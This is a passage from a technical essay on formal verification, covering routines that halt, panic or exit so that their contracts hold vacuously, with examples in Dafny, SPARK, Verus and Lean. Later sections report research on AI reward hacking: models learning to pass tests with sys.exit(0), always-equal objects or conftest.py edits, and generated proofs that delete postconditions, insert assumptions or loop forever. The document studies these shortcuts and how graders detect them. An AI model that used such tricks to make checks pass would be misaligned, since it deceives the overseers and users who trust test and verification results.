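The second mistake is to declare that a function never returns when it does. Imagine a C function `log_and_stop` that has the postcondition `false` but, through a bug, only writes a message. The verifier treats everything after the call as unreachable, so it accepts a following `return 0` even in a function that should return the square root of 10. When the program runs, it returns 0. This contract is a false axiom of the harmful kind. Ada's `Program_Error` safeguard wouldn't help here, because Ada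 compilers are expected to put the check at the end of the procedure's own body, and `log_and_stop` is compiled from C.

According to AdaCore, GNATprove assumes by default that a procedure without a body terminates and raises no exceptions, but it does not assume termination if the procedure is marked `No_Return`. These defaults matter most when nobody has written a contract. GNATprove's check for exits applies to calls to routines marked `Program_Exit`, so an imported C routine needs that mark if it can end the process.

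Users can choose how Frama-C generates a contract for a function without a body. In the ACSL and Frama-C modes, the contract includes `exits \false`. Safe mode leaves the exit behaviour open and adds the precondition `\false`, so the verifier rejects every reachable call until someone writes a contract to replace the generated one.

People have to check whatever the tools assume. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* describes a development process in which peer reviewers must confirm that Ada code outside SPARK meets the verifier's assumptions.

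| Language or tool | How to declare that a routine never returns | How to forbid exit in `isqrt` |
|---|---|---|
| ACSL and Frama-C | `ensures \false`, or the attribute `noreturn` | `exits \false` |
| SPARK 26 | `No_Return` | leave out `Program_Exit` |
| Rust | return type `!` | not possible in the type |
| Verus | postcondition `false` | leave the exit routine without a specification, or give it the precondition `false` |
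| JML | `diverges true` and `ensures false` | `diverges false`, the default |

All of these depend on honest contracts for the foreign functions that `isqrt` calls.

### When exit code 0 looks like success

Exit calls cause a separate problem for tests. A test harness, the program that runs the tests, often judges a run by its exit code. Code 0 conventionally means success, but a program can exit with code 0 without having run the tests.

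Suppose that a file called `solution.py` contains this square root:

```python
import sys

def isqrt(n):
    sys.exit(0)
```

The harness runs a short script in a new process:

```python
from solution import isqrt

assert isqrt(10) == 3
```

If `isqrt` returned 0, the assertion would fail and Python would exit with a non-zero code. Because `isqrt` calls `sys.exit(0)` instead, Python exits with code 0 before it makes the assertion's comparison. A harness that checks only the exit code therefore records a pass, even though `isqrt` returned no result.

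The harness could catch `SystemExit`, the exception that `sys.exit` raises, and count it as a failure. This would not work for a function body that calls `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process without raising an exception.

### Models trained where `sys.exit(0)` worked

This trick matters for AI systems because developers use test results to train them. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the test harness is carelessly written, a model can score as well by exiting early as by solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

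Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where three hacks could earn the reward: calling `sys.exit(0)`, using an object that compares equal to everything, and creating a `conftest.py` file, which the Python testing tool pytest loads automatically and which can change the results it reports.

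The models learned about the hacks either from their prompt or from synthetic documents added to their earlier training. The models that learned to hack also showed misaligned behaviour in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

Outside researchers had no access to the weights or training details of Anthropic's Claude models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with the same three hacks available. To keep the problems hard, they removed any that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the required reasoning format.

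In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. A configuration mistake produced a third setting that combined the two. The misalignment score in this table is an average over six evaluations:

| Source of information about the hacks | Models that learned to hack | Misalignment score |
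|---|---|---|
| Prompt | all four, in most training configurations | 4.0% to 6.4% in the four runs with the most egregious misalignment |
| Synthetic documents | both Olmo models, neither GPT-OSS model | 5.7% to 12.8% in the four Olmo runs |
| Both | all four | 2.3% to 14.8% in four listed runs |

The evidence that models learned to hack is much stronger than the evidence that hacking made them misaligned. In the 12.8% run, the Frame Colleague evaluation had a misalignment rate of 65%, while the other five averaged about 2.4%. The comparison model for that run, trained the same way but with the hacks disabled, also became slightly more misaligned. In the combined setting, the largest GPT-OSS model's score fell. Two of the four models had also become more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this effect. Golechha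 and colleagues conclude that reward hacking was consistent but the resulting misalignment varied.

Both studies scored programs by running tests, and neither used a verifier. They show that training can teach a model to exploit a known gap in a grader, even when it is prompted not to, but not how often a model would look for such a gap in a verifier. The main hacking rates pool the three hacks, so they don't show how often the models used `sys.exit(0)`.

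A verifier analyses the program without running it, and one that checks only the `ensures` clause accepts both `exit(0)` and `exit(1)`. The careless harness accepts only `exit(0)`, so a grader that verifies a program this way and then runs it under that harness would still pass an `isqrt` that calls `exit(0)`. The clause `exits \exit_status != 0` would make the verifier reject that body, but it would still allow `isqrt` to exit with code 1 on every input. Ruling out both exits requires `exits \false`.

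## Dafny's expect and other runtime checks that the verifier assumes

Dafny rules out run-time errors such as a bad array index, and it requires every loop and recursive call to terminate unless the programmer writes `decreases *`. A program that passes these checks can still stop without a result, because Dafny's `expect` statement halts the program when its condition is false. Dafny has no clause like ACSL's `exits` or SPARK's `Exceptional_Cases`, so a method's contract can't limit when the method may halt.

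Dafny's reference manual gives `expect` two effects. The verifier assumes that the condition is true, and the compiler adds a check of the condition to the program. If the check fails, the program halts immediately with a message, which can include a value that the programmer supplies:

```dafny
expect n > 0, "n must be positive";
```

This makes `expect` a runtime-checked assumption. It sits between Dafny's `assert` and `assume`:

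| Statement | During the proof | In the compiled program | If P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert P` | Dafny must prove P and can then use it | nothing | verification fails |
| `assume P` | Dafny uses P without proof | nothing | the program carries on |
| `expect P` | Dafny uses P without proof | a check of P | the program halts |

Dafny warns about an `assume` statement and does not compile it until the programmer adds the attribute `{:axiom}` to take responsibility for the assumption. The manual describes no such warning for `expect`.

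During the proof, `expect false` has the same effect as `assume false`, the translation that lets a square root function that panics satisfy any postcondition. The reasoning is sound because no run continues past a failed check.

### What expect is for

The manual lists four uses. One is checking code that Dafny can't verify. Suppose a library in another language provides a method `Random`, which should return a natural number below n. If `Random` had the postcondition `r < n`, Dafny would trust it on every call. The manual instead leaves `Random` without a postcondition and puts a wrapper around it, named `CheckedRandom` here:

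```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: nat)

method CheckedRandom(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r < n
{
  r := Random(n);
  expect r < n;
}
```

The attribute `{:extern}` marks a declaration whose code is elsewhere. If `Random(6)` returns 9, the program halts before the 9 reaches a caller that relies on the postcondition.

The manual points out that −4 would still pass the check, because the type `nat` excludes negative numbers but nothing enforces this on a value that comes from outside Dafny. The remedy is to declare the result of `Random` as `int` and to expect `0 <= r` as well.

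The other problem is that, with the stronger check, the wrapper halts on every call with n = 0, since no natural number is below 0. Verification doesn't reveal this, because the halted runs satisfy the postcondition vacuously. Adding `requires n != 0` to both methods makes Dafny report the mistake at the call.

`expect` is also used in testing. The attribute `{:test}` marks a method as a unit test, and the command `dafny test` runs all such methods. Fedchin, Dean and colleagues introduced `expect` for this purpose, as they describe in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*. When Dafny compiles a program to C#, a failed `expect` throws an exception, so the test halts and fails, as it should when it finds a wrong answer.

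The toolkit can also write the tests. It uses the verifier to find inputs that reach each part of a method and turns the method's postcondition into an `expect` on the result. Fedchin and colleagues generated 918 tests for 436 methods in two libraries. About half of the tests didn't check the result because the methods they tested had no postcondition.

One test ran for two hours before the team killed it, and it led the developers to an external encryption library that wasn't behaving as they expected. An `expect` placed after the call to the library could not have reported the problem, because the call never returned.

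The manual's last two uses, debugging and testing the compiler, both pair `expect` with `assert`:

```dafny
assert P;
expect P;
```

If Dafny can't prove P, a programmer can run the program to look for an input that makes P false. If Dafny has proved P and the `expect` still fails at run time, the compiler has a bug. The `assert` must come before the `expect`, because Dafny assumes P after an `expect` and would then prove the `assert` trivially.

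### Two square roots that verify

The simplest way to misuse `expect` in a square root is this:

```dafny
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  expect false;
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny verifies the method, and every call halts. The next version always tries the same answer, like the Rust version that guessed 3:

```dafny
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
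  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := 5;
  expect r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1);
}
```

This also verifies. For n from 0 to 99, it returns the correct root, 5, on the 11 inputs from 25 to 35 and halts on the other 89.

Dafny accepts the method for the same reason that a partial-correctness check accepts the guess of 3. Before the `expect`, Dafny only has to prove that the postcondition implies itself, so the precondition is `true` when halting is allowed. If halting were forbidden, the precondition would be 25 ≤ n < 36, and the proof would fail because the contract permits every n ≥ 0. A programmer can forbid halting by putting an `assert` with the same condition before the `expect`, and Dafny will then reject the method.

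An `expect` can also take the place of an unfinished proof. Suppose the loop is correct, but the programmer hasn't found the invariant r·r ≤ n. An `expect` after the loop lets Dafny assume the missing fact. Dafny still has to prove that the loop ends, but it no longer needs the invariant, and the check never fails at run time because the loop is correct.

| Body | Does it verify? | Inputs from 0 to 99 on which it returns |
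|---|---|---|
| `expect false` | yes | 0 |
| guess 5, then `expect` the postcondition | yes | 11 |
| correct loop without the invariant, then `expect` | yes, once Dafny proves that the loop ends | 100 |

An ordinary verification run reports success for all three. Dafny (2023) introduced `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, which warns when a proof succeeds without using the statement it was meant to prove. This helps with the first body, where assuming `false` is enough to prove anything. It doesn't help with the body that guesses 5, because the assumption there is true for some inputs and the proof works because the assumption and the postcondition are the same.

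### What a checked postcondition guarantees

Replacing the `expect` in the guessing version with `assume {:axiom}` doesn't change the proof, but the compiler leaves the condition out of the program. `Isqrt(10)` then returns 5, and a caller that relies on the postcondition continues with a wrong root.

With `expect`, that caller never receives the 5. An `expect` that checks the whole postcondition just before the return guarantees that every value the method returns is correct, but not that the method returns one. An `assume` guarantees neither, since after `assume {:axiom} false` Dafny accepts a method that returns a wrong answer or loops forever.

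The guarantee covers only what the program checks, as the −4 from `Random` shows. It is also limited to conditions that a program can evaluate. Dafny uses the word "ghost" for code that exists only for the proof and that the compiler removes, and an `expect` can't contain ghost expressions. Suppose the author of the square-root contract had written its upper bound like this:

```dafny
ensures forall k: int :: k * k <= n ==> k <= r
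```

This postcondition requires r to be at least as large as every integer whose square is at most n. A program can't check this by trying every integer k, so Dafny doesn't allow it in an `expect`. For the same reason, Fedchin and colleagues' tool creates no runtime check for such postconditions.

The restriction makes guessing harder but doesn't prevent it. A programmer could expect n < (r+1)·(r+1), which a program can evaluate, and then prove that it implies the ghost version. A ghost postcondition also doesn't protect against `expect false`, which doesn't mention the postcondition.

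### Halting when a call reports failure

The keyword `expect` can also appear inside an assignment. Dafny has no exceptions in the usual sense. A method that might fail returns a value that records whether it succeeded. In the manual, for example, a value of type `Outcome<nat>` is either a `Success` with a number or a `Failure` with an error message.

The operator `:-` handles such values. If `TryRoot(n)` succeeds, `r :- TryRoot(n)` assigns the number to `r`. If it fails, the calling method returns at once and passes the failure to its own caller. This is a normal return, so the calling method's postcondition applies and its return type must allow for failure.

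The form `:- expect`, known as assign-or-halt, treats failure differently. Dafny assumes that the call succeeds, and the program halts if it doesn't. The calling method's return type no longer has to mention failure:

```dafny
method TryRoot(n: nat) returns (o: Outcome<nat>)
  ensures o.Success? ==>
    o.value * o.value <= n < (o.value + 1) * (o.value + 1)
{
  return Failure("no square root today");
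}

method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r :- expect TryRoot(n);
}
```

`TryRoot` returns normally on every input, and its contract allows it to fail every time. Dafny can prove the full postcondition of `Isqrt` because any number that comes with a `Success` is a correct root, even though every call to `Isqrt` halts.

The assumption in `Isqrt` doesn't contradict anything in the contract of `TryRoot`, so a search for contradictory assumptions would find nothing. With `:- assert` instead, Dafny would require a proof that `TryRoot` succeeds and would reject the program.

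### A pipeline whose tests are expect statements

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes a chatbot that writes Python by way of Dafny. The user describes a task in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the description into a Dafny specification, which the user sees only as an English summary. Once the user agrees, the model writes code and a proof, and revises them until Dafny accepts them. Dafny's compiler then produces the Python.

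In the paper's main example, a fast loop computes a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, and a postcondition requires its result to equal that of a simple recursive definition. The sample program in the model's prompt was weaker. Its method had no postcondition, and the prompt told the model to translate the user's test cases into `expect` statements in a `Main` method. A square root in that style could look like this:

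```dafny
method Isqrt(n: int) returns (r: int)
{
  r := 7;
}

method Main() {
  var t := Isqrt(10);
  expect t == 3;
}
```

Dafny verifies this program because `Isqrt` has no postcondition to prove and Dafny assumes that t is 3. The mistake appears only when `Main` runs. With `assert t == 3`, Dafny would reject the program even if `Isqrt` were correct, because it uses only the contract of a called method, and this contract doesn't constrain the result. Using `assert` in the tests would therefore have exposed the missing postcondition.

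Li and colleagues tested the chatbot on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. It produced a verified program for 144 of them, and 127 of those programs, or 77% of the full set, passed all the tests. The same model scored 86% when it wrote Python directly. Using direct Python whenever the chatbot failed to produce a verified program would have raised the chatbot's rate to about 88%.

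Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced the pipeline with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. They made ten attempts at each problem in HumanEval and in two other benchmarks, and ran the resulting Python on hidden tests:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
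| Accepted programs with no postcondition | 94.7% | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the hidden tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Vempaty and colleagues call the mismatch a defect of the metric and don't accuse the model of cheating or blame the pipeline. The model followed the example in its prompt, and Dafny correctly proved what remained, such as that loops end and indexes stay in range. It would be a mistake to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved correct". They consider the example in the prompt a plausible cause of the missing postconditions, but they didn't compare it with a different prompt.

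The hidden-test results support this reading. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed, which required returning correct answers. Most of these programs lacked a postcondition, whereas the square root with `expect false` has a complete one and satisfies it vacuously. In both cases, `expect` replaces a proof obligation with an assumption.

The tests also show that Dafny accepted many incorrect programs. On the more demanding tests of HumanEval+, the pass rate fell to 77.4%, or 1,270 attempts. Dafny had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 accepted programs, more than a fifth, failed.

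Programs with a postcondition passed less often than programs without one: 80.2% against 94.2% on HumanEval, 59.6% against 66.1% on LeetCodeDataset, and 53.2% against 62.6% on LiveCodeBench. Vempaty and colleagues warn that this doesn't show writing postconditions makes programs worse. The model chose when to write one, and it may have done so more often on harder problems.

The proposed remedy is a quick check called the ensures-binding gate. A method passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions a function or predicate from a separate specification file. The check can reject a good postcondition that is written out in full, and it can accept a named predicate that is always true.

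The team's own pipeline, VCG, applies the gate to every component, but some programs whose components had all passed still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on one Rust benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications, translation errors, faulty tests or exhausted resources could explain these failures, and the totals don't separate the causes.

The gate checks only postconditions, so an `Isqrt` with a suitable postcondition and the body `expect false` would pass it. VCG also runs programs on the examples in the problem statement, which would catch a body that always halts. A body that returned the right answers for those examples and halted on every other input would pass both checks, and only the hidden tests could catch it.

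A later rewrite can also weaken an `expect`. Li and colleagues had a language model tidy up the compiled Python, without verifying that the new version was equivalent. In the program they show, the checks in `Main` are `assert` statements, which Python skips when run with the `-O` option. A solution that relied on such a check for its postcondition could then return wrong answers, as it could with `assume`.

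### Runtime-checked assumptions in other tools

In SPARK, the same statement can behave like `expect` or like `assume`, depending on how the programmer builds the program. According to AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, GNATprove doesn't check the condition in a `pragma Assume` but relies on it in the code that follows. The body of a SPARK square root could therefore be:

```ada
R := 5;
pragma Assume (Is_Root (N, R));
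```

GNATprove can prove the postcondition `Is_Root (N, R)` from the assumption. By default the compiler ignores assertions, so a call with N = 10 returns 5. If the switch `-gnata` turns assertions on, the same call raises `Assertion_Error`. The proof is identical in both cases, so a reader of GNATprove's output can't tell whether the program will stop or return a wrong root.

This exception is also exempt from the rule that a procedure without `Exceptional_Cases` must not raise exceptions. GNATprove treats execution as stopping at a false assumption, and it reports nothing because the programmer has declared that the case can't arise. AdaCore advises inspecting assumptions carefully when the program runs without assertions, and lets programmers attach a written justification to each assumption.

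Dafny has an experimental option, `--test-assumptions`, that adds runtime checks for unproved assumptions where it can compile them. This gives an `assume` much the same effect as an `expect`. Some of the verifiers from earlier sections treat an ordinary assertion in the program as an assumption too:

| Construct | Must the verifier prove the condition? | If the condition is false at run time |
|---|---|---|
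| Dafny `expect` | no | the program halts |
| Dafny `assume {:axiom}` | no | the program carries on |
| SPARK `pragma Assume`, default build | no | the program carries on |
| SPARK `pragma Assume`, built with `-gnata` | no | the program raises an exception |
| Move `assert!`, no abort clause and strict setting off | no | the transaction aborts |
| Rust `assert!`, SeaBMC in PANIC-ABORT mode | no | the program panics |
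| Rust `assert!`, Kani | yes | the program panics |

### What dafny audit reports

The `dafny audit` command lists the places where a Dafny program relies on something unproved. These include `assume` statements, axioms, declarations that the verifier skips, and external methods with a contract. The manual's list of what the command reports does not include `expect`.

The list does include methods marked `decreases *`, which might run forever. The manual explains that such a method can't make a proof unsound, but that non-termination should be intentional. The same argument would justify listing methods that might halt on a failed `expect`. The audit currently reports a square-root method marked `decreases *`, but not one whose body is `expect false`.

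The manual suggests proving the condition of an `assume` or else converting the statement to an `expect`. Making this conversion in the version that guesses 5 stops `Isqrt(10)` from returning a wrong root. It also removes the only finding from the audit, although the method then returns on only 11 of the first hundred inputs.

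## When stopping without a result is acceptable

Engineers often prefer a halt to a wrong answer, which is why they replace an `assume` with an `expect`. Whether halting is better depends on how the rest of the system responds.

### The fail-stop argument

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) argued for building systems from "fail-fast" modules, which either work correctly or detect a fault, signal it and stop. He defined reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing within the required time. By these definitions, the panicking `isqrt` is perfectly reliable but never available. Partial correctness is a kind of reliability, while total correctness is close to availability but sets no deadline.

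Schlichting and Schneider had already described, in *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, also requires that other processors can detect the halt and can still read a protected part of the halted processor's storage. The case for stopping rests on three premises:

- A wrong value spreads to whatever uses it, and a stop prevents that.
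- A stop is visible.
- Something else can take over the work.

In Tandem's spooler, the software that queues print jobs, a process that detected a fault stopped and left a partner process to retry the operation. Gray reported that across several dozen systems, the retry failed for only 1 of 132 software faults. Gray's explanation was that most bugs left in well-tested software depend on temporary conditions, such as timing or a shortage of storage, which have changed by the time of the retry. Retrying is little help with a square root function that panics whenever n is above 100, because every retry has the same n.

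### Ariane 5 and Cloudflare

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Both ran Ada code that converted a 64-bit floating-point number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, to a 16-bit integer. The number exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767, so the conversion raised an exception that nothing handled. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later.

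Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters web traffic, had a major outage on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Its bot-detection module reads a file that lists the features a machine learning model uses to score each request. A change to database permissions added duplicates to the file, which grew from about 60 features to more than the permitted 200. Rust code in Cloudflare's new proxy engine called `unwrap` on the resulting error and panicked, and visitors saw error pages. The old engine, which still served some customers, kept running on the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero.

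Cloudflare's two engines therefore allow a fairly direct comparison between a stop and a wrong value. In the old engine, the zeros spread to customers' rules. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors, but those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. In the new engine, all traffic that depended on the module failed. During the outage, Cloudflare switched two of its own services back to an earlier version of the proxy because the impact there was smaller. The wrong value did less harm in this case, mainly because so many customers didn't use the score.

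On Ariane, stopping still let wrong values into the system. The failed conversion was in code that aligned the guidance platform before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, so a wrong result there might have been harmless. But when the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

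That misreading also weakens the premise that a stop is visible. A stop helps only if the receiver can distinguish it from a result, and a test harness that treats exit code 0 as a pass has the same problem. Cloudflare's stop was much easier to see, and an automated test detected it within minutes, but finding the cause took about three hours. The system generated a new file every five minutes, and at first some of the files were good, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack.

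In both incidents, nothing else could take over when the software stopped. Ariane's standby unit ran the same code on the same flight. The Inquiry Board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A spare can cover those, but it shares any design error. Restarting a unit in flight wasn't feasible either, because the unit could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation. Cloudflare had sent the bad file to every machine, but its engineers could replace it with an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A rocket in flight could not have waited three hours for a repair. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data.

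A verifier that requires panic freedom would have flagged both stops. For Ariane, it would have required a proof that the number fits in 16 bits. The engineers had considered this only informally. They identified seven variables at risk, protected four, and left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, on the grounds that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the number on Ariane 4, for which the software was written. But Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification. If the precondition had been written down, someone would have been responsible for checking it against Ariane 5.

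### Exhausted memory and stack

Cloudflare had set the limit of 200 features partly to keep its software from using unbounded memory. Suomela (2024), in *lean 4 and panics*, a discussion among Lean users, asked whether a "provably correct" program always works, or only works if it doesn't run out of memory first. Most verifiers prove only the weaker claim, because they leave exhausted memory and stack out of the proof.

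A stack bound is hard to prove because the source code doesn't determine how much stack a call uses. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. CompCert translates a program through eight intermediate languages, and only the later passes assign values to registers or the stack and then lay out the stack space for each call.

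A recursive `isqrt` that makes one nested call per candidate has room for about 43,700 calls on a 2 MiB stack if each call takes 48 bytes, which is enough for n up to roughly 1.9 billion. If a debug build takes 96 bytes per call, the limit on n falls to about 480 million. A precondition that rules out overflow in one build would therefore be wrong for another, and it would also have to account for the stack that the callers have already used. Heap memory is even less predictable, because a request's success can depend on what other programs on the machine are doing.

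The fail-stop argument suits a temporary memory shortage better than it suits a deliberate panic. Gray lists exhausted storage among the faults that tend to disappear on a retry. Recursion that is too deep for a given n fails every time, but a programmer can replace it with a loop that needs only a small, fixed amount of memory, as in the honest `isqrt`. A limit like Cloudflare's also helps, because it replaces an unpredictable shortage with a condition on the input. A contract can state "at most 200 features", and the code that loads the file can check this and keep the previous file if the check fails.

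### Returning without an answer

An error value lets a routine return normally without doing its job. Like the Dafny method `TryRoot`, this Rust function has a contract that constrains only successes, and it never succeeds:

```rust
fn try_isqrt(n: i64) -> (r: Option<i64>)
    ensures
        match r {
            Some(x) => x * x <= n < (x + 1) * (x + 1),
            None => true,
        },
{
    None
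}
```

Leroy's definition of a verified compiler has the same form. The compiler, Comp, takes a source program S and returns either OK(C), where C is the compiled code, or Error. It counts as verified if, for every S and C:

Comp(S) = OK(C) implies that C behaves as S prescribes

Leroy points out that a compiler that always returns Error is "indeed verified, although useless". Leroy regards a compiler's success on the programs people care about as a matter of quality, to be checked by testing.

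It is reasonable to let a verified compiler return Error instead of compiled code. The developer sees the error and can change the program or try another compiler, whereas a silently miscompiled program might end up in an aircraft. Proving that compilation succeeds would also require an exact description of the programs the compiler can handle, since it returns Error for programs that exceed its capacity as well as for programs with mistakes.

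The definition allows an untrusted compiler to become a verified one. Leroy adds a validator, a program that compares S with C, and has the compiler return Error unless the validator accepts the translation. Only the validator needs a proof. The square root function that guesses and then checks its guess works the same way, except that it panics instead of returning an error. No validator can recognise every correct translation, because the general problem is undecidable, so the compiler will also return Error for some correct translations. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides, describes a similar design that stops when the check fails, and adds that "we must hope it seldom fail-stops!"

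The contract of `try_isqrt` is weak, but it isn't satisfied vacuously, because the function returns `None` and the postcondition is true of that value. A stronger postcondition can therefore fix `try_isqrt`, but it can't fix `isqrt`, which panics instead of returning.

Lean's own `panic!` also produces a value. (The tools hax and Aeneas translate Rust panics into Lean and model them separately.) In Lean's logic, a panicking expression equals a default value of the expected type, which is 0 for natural numbers. According to Lean's documentation, the array lookup `xs[i]!` likewise panics and returns the default if position i doesn't exist. When the program runs, it normally reports the panic and continues with the default. *Panic Containment*, which covers Lean's behaviour around version 4.30, reports that an ordinary panic aborts the program only if the user has set the environment variable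 `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC`. Some internal failures print a message and exit regardless of this setting.

A Lean square root that consists only of `panic!` is therefore the function that returns 0. It satisfies the full contract for n = 0 and fails it for every other n, so Lean won't accept a proof that it is correct. It would satisfy a contract that required only r·r ≤ n, but so would a body that explicitly returned 0.

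Sometimes the default is the right answer. A reply to Suomela defines multiplication by repeated addition, with a panic when the second number is 0. The default is 0, which is the correct product, and Lean accepts a proof that the function equals ordinary multiplication on all inputs. But every call eventually reaches the panicking case, so the function would never return with `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC` set. The reply gives this conflict between proof and program as the reason Lean doesn't abort by default.

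Continuing to run also causes problems, as expected from the fail-stop argument. Users in the same discussion complained of unexplained zeros in their results, and one worried that a programmer might rely on a panic to prevent a dangerous action, such as deleting a folder, without realising that the next line would still run.

### Naming the permitted stops

An author who wants to allow some stops should name the conditions under which the routine may stop and require a result on all other inputs. Let S(n) be the condition for stopping and Post the square-root postcondition. Using the strict and liberal weakest preconditions, the rule is:

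- If 0 ≤ n and S(n) is false, then wp(body, Post) must hold, so the routine returns a correct root.
- If 0 ≤ n and S(n) is true, then wlp(body, Post) must hold, so the routine may stop, but any root it returns is correct.

Setting S to `true` everywhere gives partial correctness, which the panicking `isqrt` satisfies, and setting it to `false` everywhere gives total correctness. For any other S, each permitted stop needs a reason, and someone has to check that the caller can detect the stop and proceed another way.

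The Inquiry Board concluded that every mission-critical hardware device should come with a similar statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

A square root that returns a 16-bit integer has a limit of the same kind. The largest root it can return is 32,767, so it has no correct answer once n reaches 32,768², or 2³⁰. In SPARK, the contract could be:

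```ada
procedure Isqrt (N : Natural; R : out Integer_16) with
  Post              => Is_Root (N, Integer (R)),
  Exceptional_Cases => (No_Root => N >= 2 ** 30),
  Always_Terminates;
```

The procedure must return the root for every N below 2³⁰. Leaving out `Program_Exit` forbids exit calls on all inputs. Verus' `no_unwind when` can forbid panics for N below 2³⁰ and allow them otherwise.

The 64-bit `isqrt` has no need to stop without a result, because every n from 0 upwards has a root that fits the result type. S should therefore be `false`, which forbids panics, exceptions and exit calls and requires a proof of termination. If callers may also pass negative numbers, `try_isqrt` can handle them if its contract changes from `None => true` to `None => n < 0`. The body that always returns `None` then fails verification, because the contract no longer permits `None` for n = 10.

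## What generated code has done and which shortcuts graders look for

The earlier examples of routines that stop to avoid a proof are made up. Language models now write large amounts of verified code, so it matters whether they use the same trick. Five papers on training or testing such models, published between 2024 and 2026, describe altered contracts, unchecked assumptions and an endless loop. None reports a model that got past a verifier with `expect`, a panic or an exit call.

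Two findings from earlier sections are similar, but neither shows generated code satisfying a verified postcondition by never returning a result. Models learned to call `sys.exit(0)` when a test harness rewarded it, but this got them past tests, not a verifier. Dafny accepted thousands of generated programs that had no postcondition to get around.

### What models have written

Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, had a fine-tuned Llama model generate 43 million Rust programs with Verus proofs, as training data for a smaller model. They found that fine-tuned models, especially small ones, tended to cheat, and that without a filter a model trained on its own output would cheat more and more. They describe these patterns:

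- **Changing the specification.** This was the most common. In one example, the model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned the postconditions into extra preconditions and left nothing to prove.
- **Adding an assumption.** A function had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. After its loop, the model inserted an `assume` stating that they all were.
- **Looping forever.** The model put an endless loop just before the return, so Verus treated the return as unreachable and accepted the postcondition.

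The endless loop is the recorded shortcut most similar to the panicking `isqrt`. Verus now blocks it by requiring a decreasing measure for every loop. When Di and colleagues moved their data to the stricter version, the number of verified programs fell from 7.7 million to 6.9 million. The new version also reorganised parts of Verus' library, which broke legitimate programs, so the drop doesn't measure the number of endless loops.

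Larger and newer models also change specifications. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of several sizes to write Dafny. At the start of training, 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on model size, failed a tampering check, mostly because the model had rewritten a contract it was supposed to leave alone.

In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 150 short Verus functions and let them return the whole file. Of the final attempts on tasks that a model never solved, 5% verified, but only after a forbidden edit to the code or the specification. For GPT-5.6-terra, the share was 27% of 66 attempts. On a second set of tasks, where the model supplied only the body of one proof function, the share was 1% or less. Limiting what the model could edit seems to have worked better than forbidding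 the edits, although the two sets of tasks also differ in length and difficulty.

All these figures count only shortcuts that a filter caught. An attempt using a shortcut that the filter didn't recognise would have counted as a success, so the absence of halting programs from the record is weak evidence that models don't write them.

### What the published checks cover

Graders usually compare the submitted specification with the original and run a bypass scan, which searches the submitted code for constructs that make the verifier accept something unproved.

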